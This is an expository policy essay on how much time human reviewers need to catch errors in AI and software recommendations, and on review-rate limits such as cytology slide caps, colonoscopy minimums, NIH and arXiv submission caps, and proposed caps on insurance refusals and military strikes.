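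Patent examiners still say they are short of time. *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes six focus groups with nearly 50 examiners. In most groups, examiners said they often do not finish a thorough search. Patent office officials told GAO that more time brings diminishing returns and that applicants are satisfied, but applicants want patents, so they are poor judges of whether the office grants too many. By the office's own data, 16 percent of patents failed at least one legal requirement in fiscal year 2023. Datta and Shinbashi (2026), of the law firm Buchalter, report that since October 2025 examiners have had to meet 100 percent of their production goal, up from 95 percent.

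Examiners who were short of time leaned towards granting because a refusal needs a written reason. In WISeR, a refusal needs a detailed letter and an approval does not, so a hurried clinician might approve too much. At Cigna, denying was reportedly quicker. Hurried reviewers probably lean towards whichever answer takes the least work, and the institution's rules determine who is harmed by that.

### Time to reject a wrong suggestion

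Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether more time helps people reject an AI's mistakes. They asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, using ten facts such as absences and past failures. The workers practised on 15 cases and learned that the AI was 85 percent accurate. They then had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to judge each of 36 more cases, with the AI's prediction shown from the start. They could not move on early. In eight cases the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, producing errors that a practised participant should be able to spot.

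Participants rejected 48 percent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. The increase was about one percentage point per extra second, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.8. In the other 28 cases, including seven where the AI was also wrong, they disagreed with it about 10 percent of the time, however long they had. Extra time apparently did little to help participants catch mistakes they lacked the knowledge to see.

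The researchers interpret the result as a weakening of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. If so, more time should also make people less attached to their own first answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on AI support for emergency clinicians, reports that participants who decided before seeing the AI's recommendation were more likely to switch to its answer when they had more time. A longer review can therefore raise or lower the override rate, depending on whether reviewers see the AI's answer before or after forming their own.

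In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each round, they had a time limit for half the images. Their estimates were better with the AI, but some of the improvement may have come from practice, since everyone used the AI in the second round. In about 7 percent of cases, an expert dropped an accurate estimate in favour of an inaccurate one from the AI. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

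The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's own first answer, and it had more influence under the time limit. With equal weights, an expert who first estimated 40 percent and then saw an AI estimate of 60 percent would end at 50 percent. That is sensible if the two estimates are equally good, but moving towards the AI's estimate is a bias when the expert had good reason to think it was wrong.

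Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation under time limits and another in which they relied on it less. An institution should therefore not assume that the pathologists' result holds for its own reviewers.

### Making people wait or decide first

Reviewers can spend extra minutes without thinking any harder, so some researchers have tried to control how people use the time. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three designs, called cognitive forcing functions, in an experiment with 199 people. One delayed the AI's suggestion by 30 seconds while showing a notice that the AI was processing the image. Another showed the suggestion only on request. The third required people to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, then let them change their answer.

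Together, the designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with showing people the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so staff might look for ways around them. The 30-second wait came before the suggestion, when people could still form their own view. A timer that blocks the "approve" button after the recommendation appears may work less well.

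Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested adding pauses when people's trust in the AI was particularly high or low. Their participants were lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. In each of 30 cases, participants first answered without the AI's help, then saw its answer, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI.

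When the doctors had high trust in the AI, they switched to 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own first answer, compared with 8 percent when they trusted it less. But low trust also made them reject more of the correct diagnoses that contradicted theirs, 68 percent compared with 40 percent at high trust.

Pauses reduced the acceptance of wrong advice but did not help people who were rejecting correct advice. Giving these people reasons that supported the AI's answer did help. Each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 lay people, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. An institution would also have to keep asking its reviewers how much they trusted the software, because Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer trust from behaviour.

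Forced reflection can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three interventions meant to force reflection did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. An institution that adds a waiting period would need to test whether its own reviewers use the time to think.

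### Experts who follow wrong advice

Experienced reviewers are less prone to automation bias, but they still show it. In the mammography experiment that the EDPS describes (Dratsch and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists graded about 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80 percent and about 20 percent.

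A meta-analysis that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26 percent. This effect is much smaller than the one in the mammography experiment, perhaps because the studies covered tasks such as prescribing drugs and reading heart traces, in which doctors may have had other evidence. In Rosbach's study, too, the more experienced pathologists depended less on the AI.

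Both results show that an institution cannot rely on professional qualifications to keep its reviewers from being misled by the software's mistakes. They do not show what longer reviews would have achieved, because they compare right and wrong advice, not review times.

### Time spent without benefit

In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were better at keeping their own correct answers when the AI was wrong. They were also more likely to reject the AI's advice when it was right. People may take longer over cases they already find doubtful, so the extra time did not necessarily cause either result.

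Reviewers can even spend the extra time being persuaded. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions shown alone with predictions explained by a language model. People followed the AI more when they saw explanations, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Those who saw the most persuasive explanations took much longer to decide, so they would have seemed the most careful group to anyone judging by review times.

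Naito notes that explanations have often failed to reduce automation bias, but they seem to help when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A link to the line in the notes that records a failed treatment would meet that condition, but a fluent paragraph about why the patient does not qualify would not if the clinician still had to read the whole file to check it.

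Higher stakes are no more reliable as a remedy. In *Raising the Stakes*, people tended to defer to wrong advice more when the stakes were higher. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found, in an experiment with 853 people, that those who saw AI advice overrode it more often and gave more correct answers when money depended on their answers. They were still less willing to say that they did not know than people without AI advice. For an insurance clinician, "I don't know" may be the most useful answer, because it would lead her to ask the surgeon for the missing scan.

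### When a person and an AI do better together

Human review often rests on the assumption that a person and a machine will be more accurate together than either is alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested this assumption in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better.

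Most of those experiments used older and weaker AI than institutions can buy now, so in many tasks the AI has probably become more accurate relative to human reviewers. Review may still be useful, since a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could prevent the few worst mistakes.

In their second experiment, with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues set up conditions in which people and an AI should have done well together. The participants had three useful facts about each student that the AI lacked. Participants working alone were right 61.9 percent of the time and the AI 60 percent, and the two agreed in only 62.3 percent of cases. These figures imply that at least one of them was right in about 80 percent of cases. The groups who worked with the AI still scored between 61 and 61.9 percent, so they got almost none of the possible benefit.

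Giving people more time on the doubtful cases did not solve this, and hiding the AI's prediction helped much more than any way of allocating the time. One group had 25 seconds for predictions in which the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds for the rest. When a low-confidence prediction was wrong, this group was right 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 61.8 percent for people who had the same 25 seconds but never saw the prediction. Telling another group that the AI's confidence was low raised accuracy in those cases only to 43.8 percent.

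A reviewer can improve on the software only if she makes different mistakes. Suppose the software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer working alone would be wrong in 200. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in 20 cases and they disagree in 260. The reviewer is right in 80 of those and the software in 180.

She would leave 100 errors if she always accepted the software's answer and 200 if she always kept her own. To do better than the software, she has to settle more than 69 percent of the disagreements correctly. At 80 percent, she would leave 72 errors, 52 from disagreements she settled wrongly and 20 from cases in which both were wrong.

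To pick the right side that often, she needs information that the software misread or did not use, such as the scan itself or a phone call to the surgeon. She also needs to learn which of her disagreements were justified. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants learned the correct answer after every case, but an insurance clinician may hear about a wrongful refusal months later, if the patient appeals. Without feedback, she cannot tell whether overriding the software more often would help or harm patients.

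### From the laboratory to claims and targets

Most of these experiments make review easier than it is at work. The AI was wrong in 15 of the 36 cases in Rastogi's first experiment, and Srinivasan and Thomason's doctors saw an AI that was right 71 percent of the time. Reviewers who see one error in a hundred cases will probably be less alert. A half-hour session also can't show how people review after months of agreeing with the AI. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were already refusing fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests.

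In other ways the experiments are harder than real work. Many participants were online workers who had a few minutes' training and could not look up a record or ask a colleague. Clinicians and intelligence officers have more knowledge and may take more care because somebody could be hurt. But the experiments usually leave out quotas and managers, which seem to have mattered more in Robodebt than any mental bias.

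The patent studies apply best to insurance claims, because patent examiners and insurance clinicians are both trained professionals who compare long documents with legal criteria under a production target. But the studies measure the effect of taking two or three hours from an examiner who has about 20, so an insurer cannot use them to judge whether ten minutes per claim is enough. For PxDx, more time would have made little difference, because a doctor could not have learned why the patient needed the test by spending an extra minute on the same two codes.

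This evidence applies less directly to military targeting. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested how people identified aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst, but its 9,000 participants were members of the public in nine countries. An officer at war has better training, sees intelligence that may be false or out of date, and may never learn whether the man he approved as a target belonged to an armed group. A longer review would have helped the Israeli officer catch more mistaken identities only if he had used the time to look at the intelligence behind the machine's recommendation.

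An institution could test how much more time helps its own reviewers catch errors. A health insurer could plant known errors in the queue and randomly give clinicians five, ten or twenty minutes per file, with the software's recommendation hidden at first in half the cases. If clinicians caught 60 percent of the errors in five minutes, 80 percent in ten and 82 percent in twenty, the insurer could justify requiring ten minutes per file. It would not have that evidence for a minimum copied from another field, such as the one doctors use for colonoscopy.

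## Forms of review-rate limit and where they have been tried

An insurer that found ten minutes of review per file worthwhile could stop clinicians from signing before ten minutes have passed, or limit each clinician to 36 files in a six-hour day. Both rules are review-rate limits, which cap how many decisions people may review, admit to review or act on in a given period. The table compares five forms of limit, using invented numbers.

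| Form | Example | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on cases per reviewer | A clinician decides at most 36 files a day | Her workload, and so her average pace if her hours are fixed | How she divides her time among the files, and what happens to the rest of the queue |
| Minimum review time | Nobody may sign before ten minutes | The shortest time any case gets | What she does in those minutes, and the length of the queue |
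| Cap on total cases admitted | The insurer takes in 1,000 files a week | The number of files entering the queue | How much work each file needs, and how closely anyone reads it |
| Cap per submitter | Each surgeon sends at most 20 requests a month | The number of files from any one source | The number of surgeons, and the size of each file |
| Cap on decisions acted on | The insurer sends at most 50 refusals a day | How many people wrongful refusals can harm in a day | How carefully anyone reviewed those 50 |

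The form of a limit can determine whether it has any effect. One Cigna doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month. A cap of 100 a day would have limited her to about 2,000 over 20 working days. A cap on how many claims each medical practice could submit would probably have changed very little, because Cigna's own list determined which claims reached her.

### A hundred slides a day

Cervical cancer screening has long had a cap on cases per reviewer. A screener searches each slide under a microscope for abnormal cells, and most slides have none. Under US rules based on a 1988 law, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours across all the laboratories where they work.

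Spread over eight hours, 100 slides get 4.8 minutes each, the figure in a presentation from CDC (2016), the US public health agency. A screener who spends less than eight hours a day on slides has a smaller allowance:

hours examining slides × 100 ÷ 8.

Six hours allow 75 slides. Without this adjustment, a screener could stay within the limit by rushing through 100 slides before lunch.

Under federal guidance, 100 slides a day is an absolute maximum that laboratories should not use as a performance target. Gagnon's *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (2012) explains that a supervisor sets each screener's maximum according to their performance and reassesses it every six months. To judge that performance, the supervisor rechecks 10 percent of the cases the screener read as negative. The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, has proposed a stricter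 limit of 80 gynecologic slides a day, or 100 if the screener also examines other kinds. At 80 slides, a screener working eight hours has six minutes for each.

The rule for computer-assisted slides is the closest precedent for reviewing a machine's recommendations. Software scans the slide and selects areas for the screener to examine. If she sees nothing abnormal there, she can report the slide as negative. Otherwise, she must examine the whole slide, as a pathologist explains in CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, assigns each kind of review a different share of the daily limit.

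| Review | Counts as | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected areas only | Half a slide | 2.4 minutes |
| Whole slide, without software | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| Selected areas, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

A screener who never needed to look beyond the selected areas could review 200 slides a day. If one slide in five needed a full examination, each slide would count as 0.7 on average (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5), and she could review about 142. The software lets her review more slides, but the increase is smaller on days when more of them need a full examination. A laboratory that rewards volume would still give her a reason to avoid full examinations, since each one triples the slide's count toward her daily limit.

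Fixed limits also go out of date. In a comment for a screeners' professional society, Roberson (2012) pointed out that the limit of 100 slides predates automated screening, and asked for more accurate records that separate screening from data entry and rest breaks. A laboratory that counts an hour of typing as screening lets its staff spend only 4.2 minutes on each slide. Federal inspectors cited one laboratory for not properly recording slides and hours, and for having no procedure to lower the limit on shorter days.

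The slide limit shows that a government can cap each reviewer's caseload and adjust the cap when software takes over part of the search, but it does not show that 4.8 minutes per slide is enough.

### Six minutes for a colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera to the far end of the colon and inspects the lining while withdrawing the camera, mainly to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Professional societies recommend that the withdrawal take at least six minutes, not counting time spent removing polyps, according to the review *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition*. This is a minimum review time set by a professional standard rather than a law.

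Doctors who take longer over a colonoscopy find adenomas in more patients. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, an analysis of 31,780 examinations, predicted that doctors would find an adenoma in 13.6 percent of patients with a withdrawal time of six minutes, 21.0 percent at eight and 28.2 percent at ten. It found no sign that more time stopped helping after six minutes.

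But finding an adenoma can itself lengthen the examination, because the doctor stops to inspect and remove it. *Colonoscopy Quality and Adherence to Postpolypectomy Surveillance Guidelines* reports that withdrawal in one American clinic system took an average of 7.4 minutes when the result was normal and 10.2 minutes when there were adenomas. If recorded times include removal, part of the correlation between time and detection exists because finding adenomas takes up time. Careful doctors may also be both slower and better at spotting growths, in which case forcing a careless doctor to slow down would improve detection less than the correlation suggests.

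Studies that required doctors to take longer have had mixed results. Sawhney and colleagues (2008) followed an institution that introduced a seven-minute minimum. The share of examinations meeting it rose from about 65 percent to nearly all, but doctors did not find more polyps. In a randomised trial by Zhao and colleagues (2022), doctors found adenomas in about 37 percent of patients when they took at least nine minutes and in 27 percent when they took at least six. The difference in time was larger in the trial, and its doctors may have used the extra minutes more attentively than staff complying with a policy.

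Enforcing a minimum time also requires records of the time spent. The clinic system had withdrawal times for only half of its 1,709 colonoscopies. Doctors met the six-minute standard in 86 percent of those, but nobody could check whether they met it in the other half.

### Six grant applications a year

Since September 25, 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has limited each principal investigator (the researcher who leads a project) to six applications a year. NIH (2025) said in its policy notice that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round.

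The cap also covers investigators who lead a project jointly, so researchers cannot easily get around it by sharing leadership. Renewals and resubmissions count toward the cap, but training and conference grants do not. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) explains that NIH counts an application after it passes administrative checks and before peer review. Applicants who withdraw after peer review, when reviewers have already spent time on the application, do not get the slot back.

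NIH expected the cap to affect few people. Only 1.3 percent of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). Such a cap might reduce the total only slightly, and it mainly protects against a few people submitting very large numbers of applications. As an invented example, suppose that 13 of 1,000 applicants send ten applications each and the other 987 send an average of one and a half, for a total of about 1,610. A limit of six would remove 52 of them, or 3 percent. If the 13 used AI to send 40 each, the same limit would remove 442 of about 2,000, or 22 percent.

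Total applications kept growing. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 funding round. NIH already had more than 35,000 under review for the January 2027 round before the small-business grant deadlines. The totals might have been higher without the cap, but NIH has published no comparison that would show by how much.

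NIH has since limited panel discussions, the most resource-intensive part of its review. Panels of scientists used to discuss about half of the applications, and most now discuss 30 to 35 percent. NIH introduced the change after a lapse in government funding in late 2025 made it miss many meetings, and kept it because of the volume of applications. If every panel followed the new range, 10,500 to 12,250 of 35,000 applications would be discussed, compared with 17,500 under the old practice. Three reviewers still write critiques of every application, and applications in the middle third can be funded without a discussion. NIH also forbids reviewers to use AI for their critiques, so they cannot use it to work faster, as applicants can.

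### Two papers a month

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators to screen what arrives. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets, as Boboris reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv's announcement of a new limit. Since October 1, 2026, each person may submit two papers per calendar month and have three active submissions at a time. Moderators could already restrict unusually prolific submitters at their discretion. arXiv calls the general limit a stopgap while it improves its tools and works out what rate is reasonable for authors who use AI.

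*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that submissions rose 4.4 percent from September to October, to a record 42,152. But October has an extra day, and the daily average rose only about 1 percent, from 1,345 to 1,360. Over the previous two years, submissions had grown nearly 3 percent a month on average. One month of data is too little to tell whether the cap slowed that growth.

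A cap per submitter cannot keep the total down if enough people submit. At two papers each, 21,076 people could have submitted October's record number of papers. The cap also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the science blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. NIH's rule is stricter because it covers the people who lead the project, no matter who sends in the forms.

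Waiting times and the number of papers from the most prolific submitters may be better tests of arXiv's limit than the total, though. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Other authors' papers could wait days or weeks as a result. If the heaviest submitters now send two papers instead of ten, other authors may get a faster answer even while the total rises.

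SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, turned away most new papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director explains that this was to ease the pressure on moderators and gain time to write a policy (Cohen, 2026). Unlike a cap per submitter, this kind of pause works immediately, and nobody can avoid it by recruiting co-authors. But it excludes good papers along with bad ones. SocArXiv also considered some empirical studies of AI in society case by case, so moderators still had to spend time on the papers it was trying to keep out.

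### The patent office's limit on claims

A cap on the number of submissions does not stop each one from getting longer. In 2007, the US patent office tried to limit the size of applications by restricting their claims, the numbered statements of what the inventor wants to protect. An examiner has to compare each claim with earlier inventions. The office adopted a rule that would have allowed applicants five independent claims, which stand on their own, and 25 claims in total. Anyone who wanted more would have had to supply a search of earlier inventions and an analysis of the results, which would have moved some of the examiner's work to the applicant.

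Opponents challenged the rule in court, and a judge blocked it the day before it was due to take effect. The office rescinded it in 2009. Because the rule never took effect, no results show whether examiners would have caught more invalid claims or applicants would have packed the same content into fewer claims.

Applicants' responses to fees give some indication of how they might have responded to limits. The European Patent Office began charging for excess claims in 2008. According to research that Naito cites, applicants then filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. At offices that charge for claims but hardly for length, written descriptions have grown longer for two decades. Applicants can now ask a language model to shorten one part of an application without giving up any protection, so limits on a single feature have become easier to avoid.

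### Flow-by-Flow

Naito combines several kinds of limit in a design he calls Flow-by-Flow, which no institution has tried. He intends it for the same fields as his growth argument, such as patent examination and academic peer review. The design keeps the work within the reviewers' capacity without requiring a judgment of a submission's content before review. If an AI model made that judgment, its errors would affect who got a review, and if people made it, they would use up the time the limit is supposed to protect.

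The design starts by estimating how much work a submission will need from features a program can count. For a patent application, these are the number of claims, the length and the number of cited references. The institution divides each count by the median for past applications in the same field, raises any result below 1 to 1, and multiplies the results:

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × max(1, x₃)^w₃.

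Each x is a count divided by its median, and each w is a weight the institution estimates from its own records of review time. With all weights at 1, an application with twice the median number of claims, length and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One with ten times the median number of claims, but only a fifth of the median length and references, scores 10 because the floor of 1 replaces the two low ratios. Without the floor, it would score 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and look like an easy case.

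The medians come from a fixed period, ideally before generative AI became common. If the institution kept updating them, a general rise in length would make long applications look normal. Nobody has checked whether such a score predicts actual review time, and Naito expects applicants to learn to keep their scores low.

The design then caps reviewers' total time, for instance at 100 hours a week for the whole office. A submission counts as finished only when someone has reviewed it to the required depth, and unfinished work carries over to the next week. The depth requirement is as important as the cap, because Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours in two months on 300,000 denials, and a limit of 100 hours a week alone would not have slowed them.

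Submitters who have proved their identity, stay within their allowance and score below a threshold go straight into the queue. Any other submission has to take a more demanding route. In Naito's example, a person waits at an office that checks their identity at the start and end of the wait. If the base time is two hours, a submission that scores eight times the threshold requires a sixteen-hour wait. A program can produce 100,000 drafts at almost no cost, but submitting them all this way would require 100,000 separate waits.

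Naito makes submitters wait rather than pay because people differ far more in wealth than in the hours they have. Rich submitters can still pay others to wait, and the wait does little to deter valuable submissions. If a submission is worth 10,000 dollars, a paid stand-in costs 30 dollars an hour and the score is twice the threshold, the base time would have to exceed 166 hours before giving up became cheaper. Naito uses the waiting room to show that a route that burdens submitters can work without judging content, taking up reviewers' time or letting people clear submissions in bulk, but he does not recommend it as it stands.

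### A protected reviewer and a growing queue

Naito's Proposition 2 sets out what the cap on review time can guarantee. Let K be the cap, A the review time that the submissions admitted this week will need, and Q the review time that the backlog still needs. Next week's backlog is

max(0, Q + A − K).

Reviewers never work more than K hours, however many submissions arrive. The backlog stays within a fixed bound only if total admissions never run more than a fixed amount ahead of this cap. If admissions (A) exceed K on average, the backlog grows without limit.

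If reviewers' hours are capped at 100 a week and 120 hours of new work arrive each week, the backlog grows by 20 hours a week. After 50 weeks it reaches 1,000 hours, and a new submission waits ten weeks. Every submission still gets a full review when its turn comes, but the cap does nothing to shorten the wait. To shorten it, the institution has to admit less work by tightening allowances, making the costly route more expensive or holding a lottery.

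If demand keeps growing while the cap stays the same, the institution has to turn away an ever larger share. Suppose demand equals the cap today and rises by 30 percent a year. After ten years, demand is 13.8 times the cap, and the institution can admit only about 7 percent of it without lengthening the queue.

The guarantee to reviewers holds almost by definition, because the institution stops work when the hours run out. It depends on capping the hours actually spent rather than the hours estimated. An institution could instead admit submissions until their estimated work reached 100 hours and require reviewers to finish them all that week. If the score underestimated the work, reviewers would then have to work longer or read less carefully.

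Naito used the simulation described earlier to compare Flow-by-Flow with hiring and better tools alone. In the median run, the work exceeded capacity in year eight with Flow-by-Flow and in year five without it. This advantage depends on the score. If applicants learned to defeat the score within about six years, Flow-by-Flow lasted longer in fewer than half of the runs. Limits per submitter were more reliable. As long as they took no resources away from hiring, they never did worse than hiring alone, and they did better in about 80 percent of runs where volume grew by 50 to 100 percent a year. If submissions also stopped getting harder to review, these limits kept the work within capacity for all 30 simulated years.

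The simulation relies on assumed growth rates and leaves out two effects. Including applicants who respond to a cap by putting more into each submission would make the limits look worse, while including the additional errors that reviewers miss when overloaded would make them look better.

### Limits on strikes

An army could review as many targets as it liked but limit how many it attacked. If one approved target in ten were wrong, a cap of 100 strikes a day would hold wrongful strikes to about ten a day, whether the software proposed 200 targets or 5,000. The cap would not require more careful review, and an officer could still approve each target in 20 seconds. It might help indirectly, because commanders who can strike only some of the targets have a reason to drop the doubtful ones.

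International talks on autonomous weapons have considered broadly similar limits. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended restricting how long such weapons operate, over what area and at what scale, so that people can exercise judgment over each attack. In 2023, the UN's group of government experts adopted a report stating that countries should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and how long, over what area and at what scale it operates. The group works by consensus, so military powers such as the United States and Russia at least did not block the wording.

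If a drone may search for targets for only 30 minutes, someone has to decide again before it continues, but unlike a cap on strikes, this limit could still allow many attacks within that time. The 2023 report's term "scale" could include the number of attacks, but the report gives no number and is not a treaty. It also covers only weapons that select and attack targets themselves, so an army whose officers approve each recommendation from Lavender or Maven could comply without slowing down.

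## Arguments for and against limits, and the other remedies

The laboratory limit on slides, the NIH cap and Naito's design all trade slower decisions for better ones. For machine recommendations, the case for that trade has six premises:

1. Some decisions need a person to examine the case before they take effect.
2. A proper examination takes time.
3. Reviewers now get more recommendations than they have time for.
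4. Institutions will not slow down unless a rule makes them.
5. Somebody can measure whether an institution keeps to a limit, and enforce it.
6. The delay does less harm than the errors that the extra time prevents.

If a critic refutes any one of these, the case for a limit in that field fails, though the others may still support a different remedy.

### Software that is more accurate than its reviewers

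If software makes fewer mistakes than people, a reviewer who overrules it may often make the decision worse. Meta says that its language models make fewer errors than its moderators. In *The Supervision Paradox*, Naito (2026) replies that such comparisons assume that an error rate measured on standard test cases carries over to real ones, and that people's error rate stays the same once they work with AI. He cites a study in which six language models repeated or elaborated on a false detail planted in a patient's case, at rates of up to 82 percent. A test that used only cases without false details would not reveal that weakness.

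He also relies on a proof that language models cannot entirely avoid false statements. But the proof does not show how rare those statements can become, and one error in ten million files would hardly justify a reviewer for each file.

Some decisions may not need a reviewer at all. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) sorts decisions by how much discretion they need and how trustworthy the software has proved in rigorous tests. Green would let trustworthy software do most of the deciding when a decision needs little discretion, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. He thinks people should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, he thinks people should also decide alone unless experiments show that the software helps them. If officials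 would trust a system only with frequent human overrides, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

By this test, an insurer can leave duplicate bills to software, but a person should judge whether a patient's earlier treatment failed. Even very good software needs some of a reviewer's time, because someone has to examine real cases to find out how accurate it is.

### Reviewers who let the clock run

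A minimum review time can make clinicians wait without making them review more carefully. A clinician who must wait ten minutes before signing can spend most of that time answering email. The colonoscopy policy shows that this concern is realistic, because it raised withdrawal times without increasing the number of polyps found.

Naito proposes a delay before the "approve" button becomes active, along with a daily cap on cases per reviewer and a ban on approving cases in batches. The ban might have had the most effect at Cigna, where one medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a month. If he had needed just 15 seconds to open and sign each one separately, the work would have taken 250 hours, about twice the productive hours in a month. Such a ban does not make reviewers read carefully, but it stops them from signing off on many cases at once without opening them.

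Reviewers are also less likely to waste time under a daily cap than under a minimum time per case. A reviewer with 36 files and six hours can finish an easy file in two minutes and spend the time she saved on a hard one. Under a ten-minute minimum, she has to wait out the other eight minutes.

More time will not help a reviewer who can no longer recognise a mistake. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that a regulation can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that they can still tell when to. Naito theorises that people who read AI output all day lose this ability because they come to regard its style as normal, so subtle errors stop looking odd even when they are paying attention. He supports this with related studies but has not measured it in reviewers. If he is right, a cap on cases would slow the decline without stopping it, because reviewers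 would still read mostly AI output.

Reid and colleagues recommend reserving a share of decisions for people to make themselves, partly to maintain their skills. This reduces the number of cases they can handle. If a clinician decided one case in ten from scratch, and that case took 20 minutes instead of ten, she would finish about 33 cases a day instead of 36.

### Who has a reason to slow down

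Institutions often choose to give reviewers too little time. Cigna decided which tests to put on its list, and the Israeli officers reportedly had permission not to check. Critics of limits can fairly say that such institutions need a duty to review properly, backed by penalties, rather than a limit on how fast they decide. But the lawsuits over PxDx show that a general duty is hard to enforce. A limit also reduces what an institution can gain by ignoring that duty.

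Naito doubts that lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers would slow institutions down without a new rule. In his account, penalties stay close to zero while errors go unnoticed, until one scandal exposes many similar errors. PxDx fits this account, since it dates from more than a decade before the ProPublica investigation. But Naito also predicts that rational decision-makers will voluntarily limit AI where mistakes have very serious consequences. They could do so only if they saw those consequences, and he argues that they mostly don't. He concedes that some companies will accept a 0.1 percent chance of a serious incident for efficiency.

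More accurate software can weaken the incentives for human review. Suppose a reviewer costs $500 a day, examines 36 cases and catches every error. If 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong, she finds nearly two errors a day, at about $280 each. If 0.1 percent are wrong, she finds one about every 28 days, at a cost of nearly $14,000. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes organisations in this position as either overpaying for supervision or quietly losing it. Some may prefer less reliable AI because it keeps their staff alert.

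An insurer may rationally decide that finding one error is not worth $14,000, but a regulator or a patient wrongly refused surgery might put a higher value on finding it.

NIH and arXiv chose to limit submissions because they had to review them. An insurer that saves money on each refusal, or an army that wants more targets, has no similar reason to limit its own decisions. The argument for a mandatory rule is therefore strongest where the institution benefits from fast decisions.

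### Splitting and relabelling decisions

A company subject to a limit can change what it counts as a decision. It could divide a ten-minute review among five people who each see one page for two minutes, so that nobody reads the whole file. It could combine 50 claims into one "decision", as an army could treat a compound of several buildings as one target. It could also record a refusal as a request for more information and leave the patient waiting. A social media company could hide a post from most users instead of removing it.

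A regulator can deal with much of this by defining a decision according to its effect on the person concerned. Any claim still unpaid after a set number of days would count as one refusal, whatever the insurer called it, and at least one reviewer would have to open the whole file. New labels would still appear, so the regulator would have to keep revising the definition.

A rule that covered only AI recommendations would be even easier to avoid. Cigna already denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Naito notes that in fields where outsiders submit text, nobody can reliably verify whether AI wrote it. Widely used detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native English writers. A limit is harder to avoid if it applies to every adverse decision, whether a machine or a colleague recommended it.

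### Patients who wait longer

A limit makes everybody in the queue wait, including people whose cases contain no error. In the invented example of 1,000 treatment requests, the software wrongly recommended refusing 50. Suppose clinicians would catch five of these errors when hurried and 40 when unhurried, but the slower pace delays all 1,000 patients by five days. The limit then adds 5,000 days of waiting and prevents 35 wrongful refusals, or about 143 days of waiting for each refusal prevented. That delay may be justified if the refusals would deny patients a necessary operation, but not if they would deny a $350 blood test.

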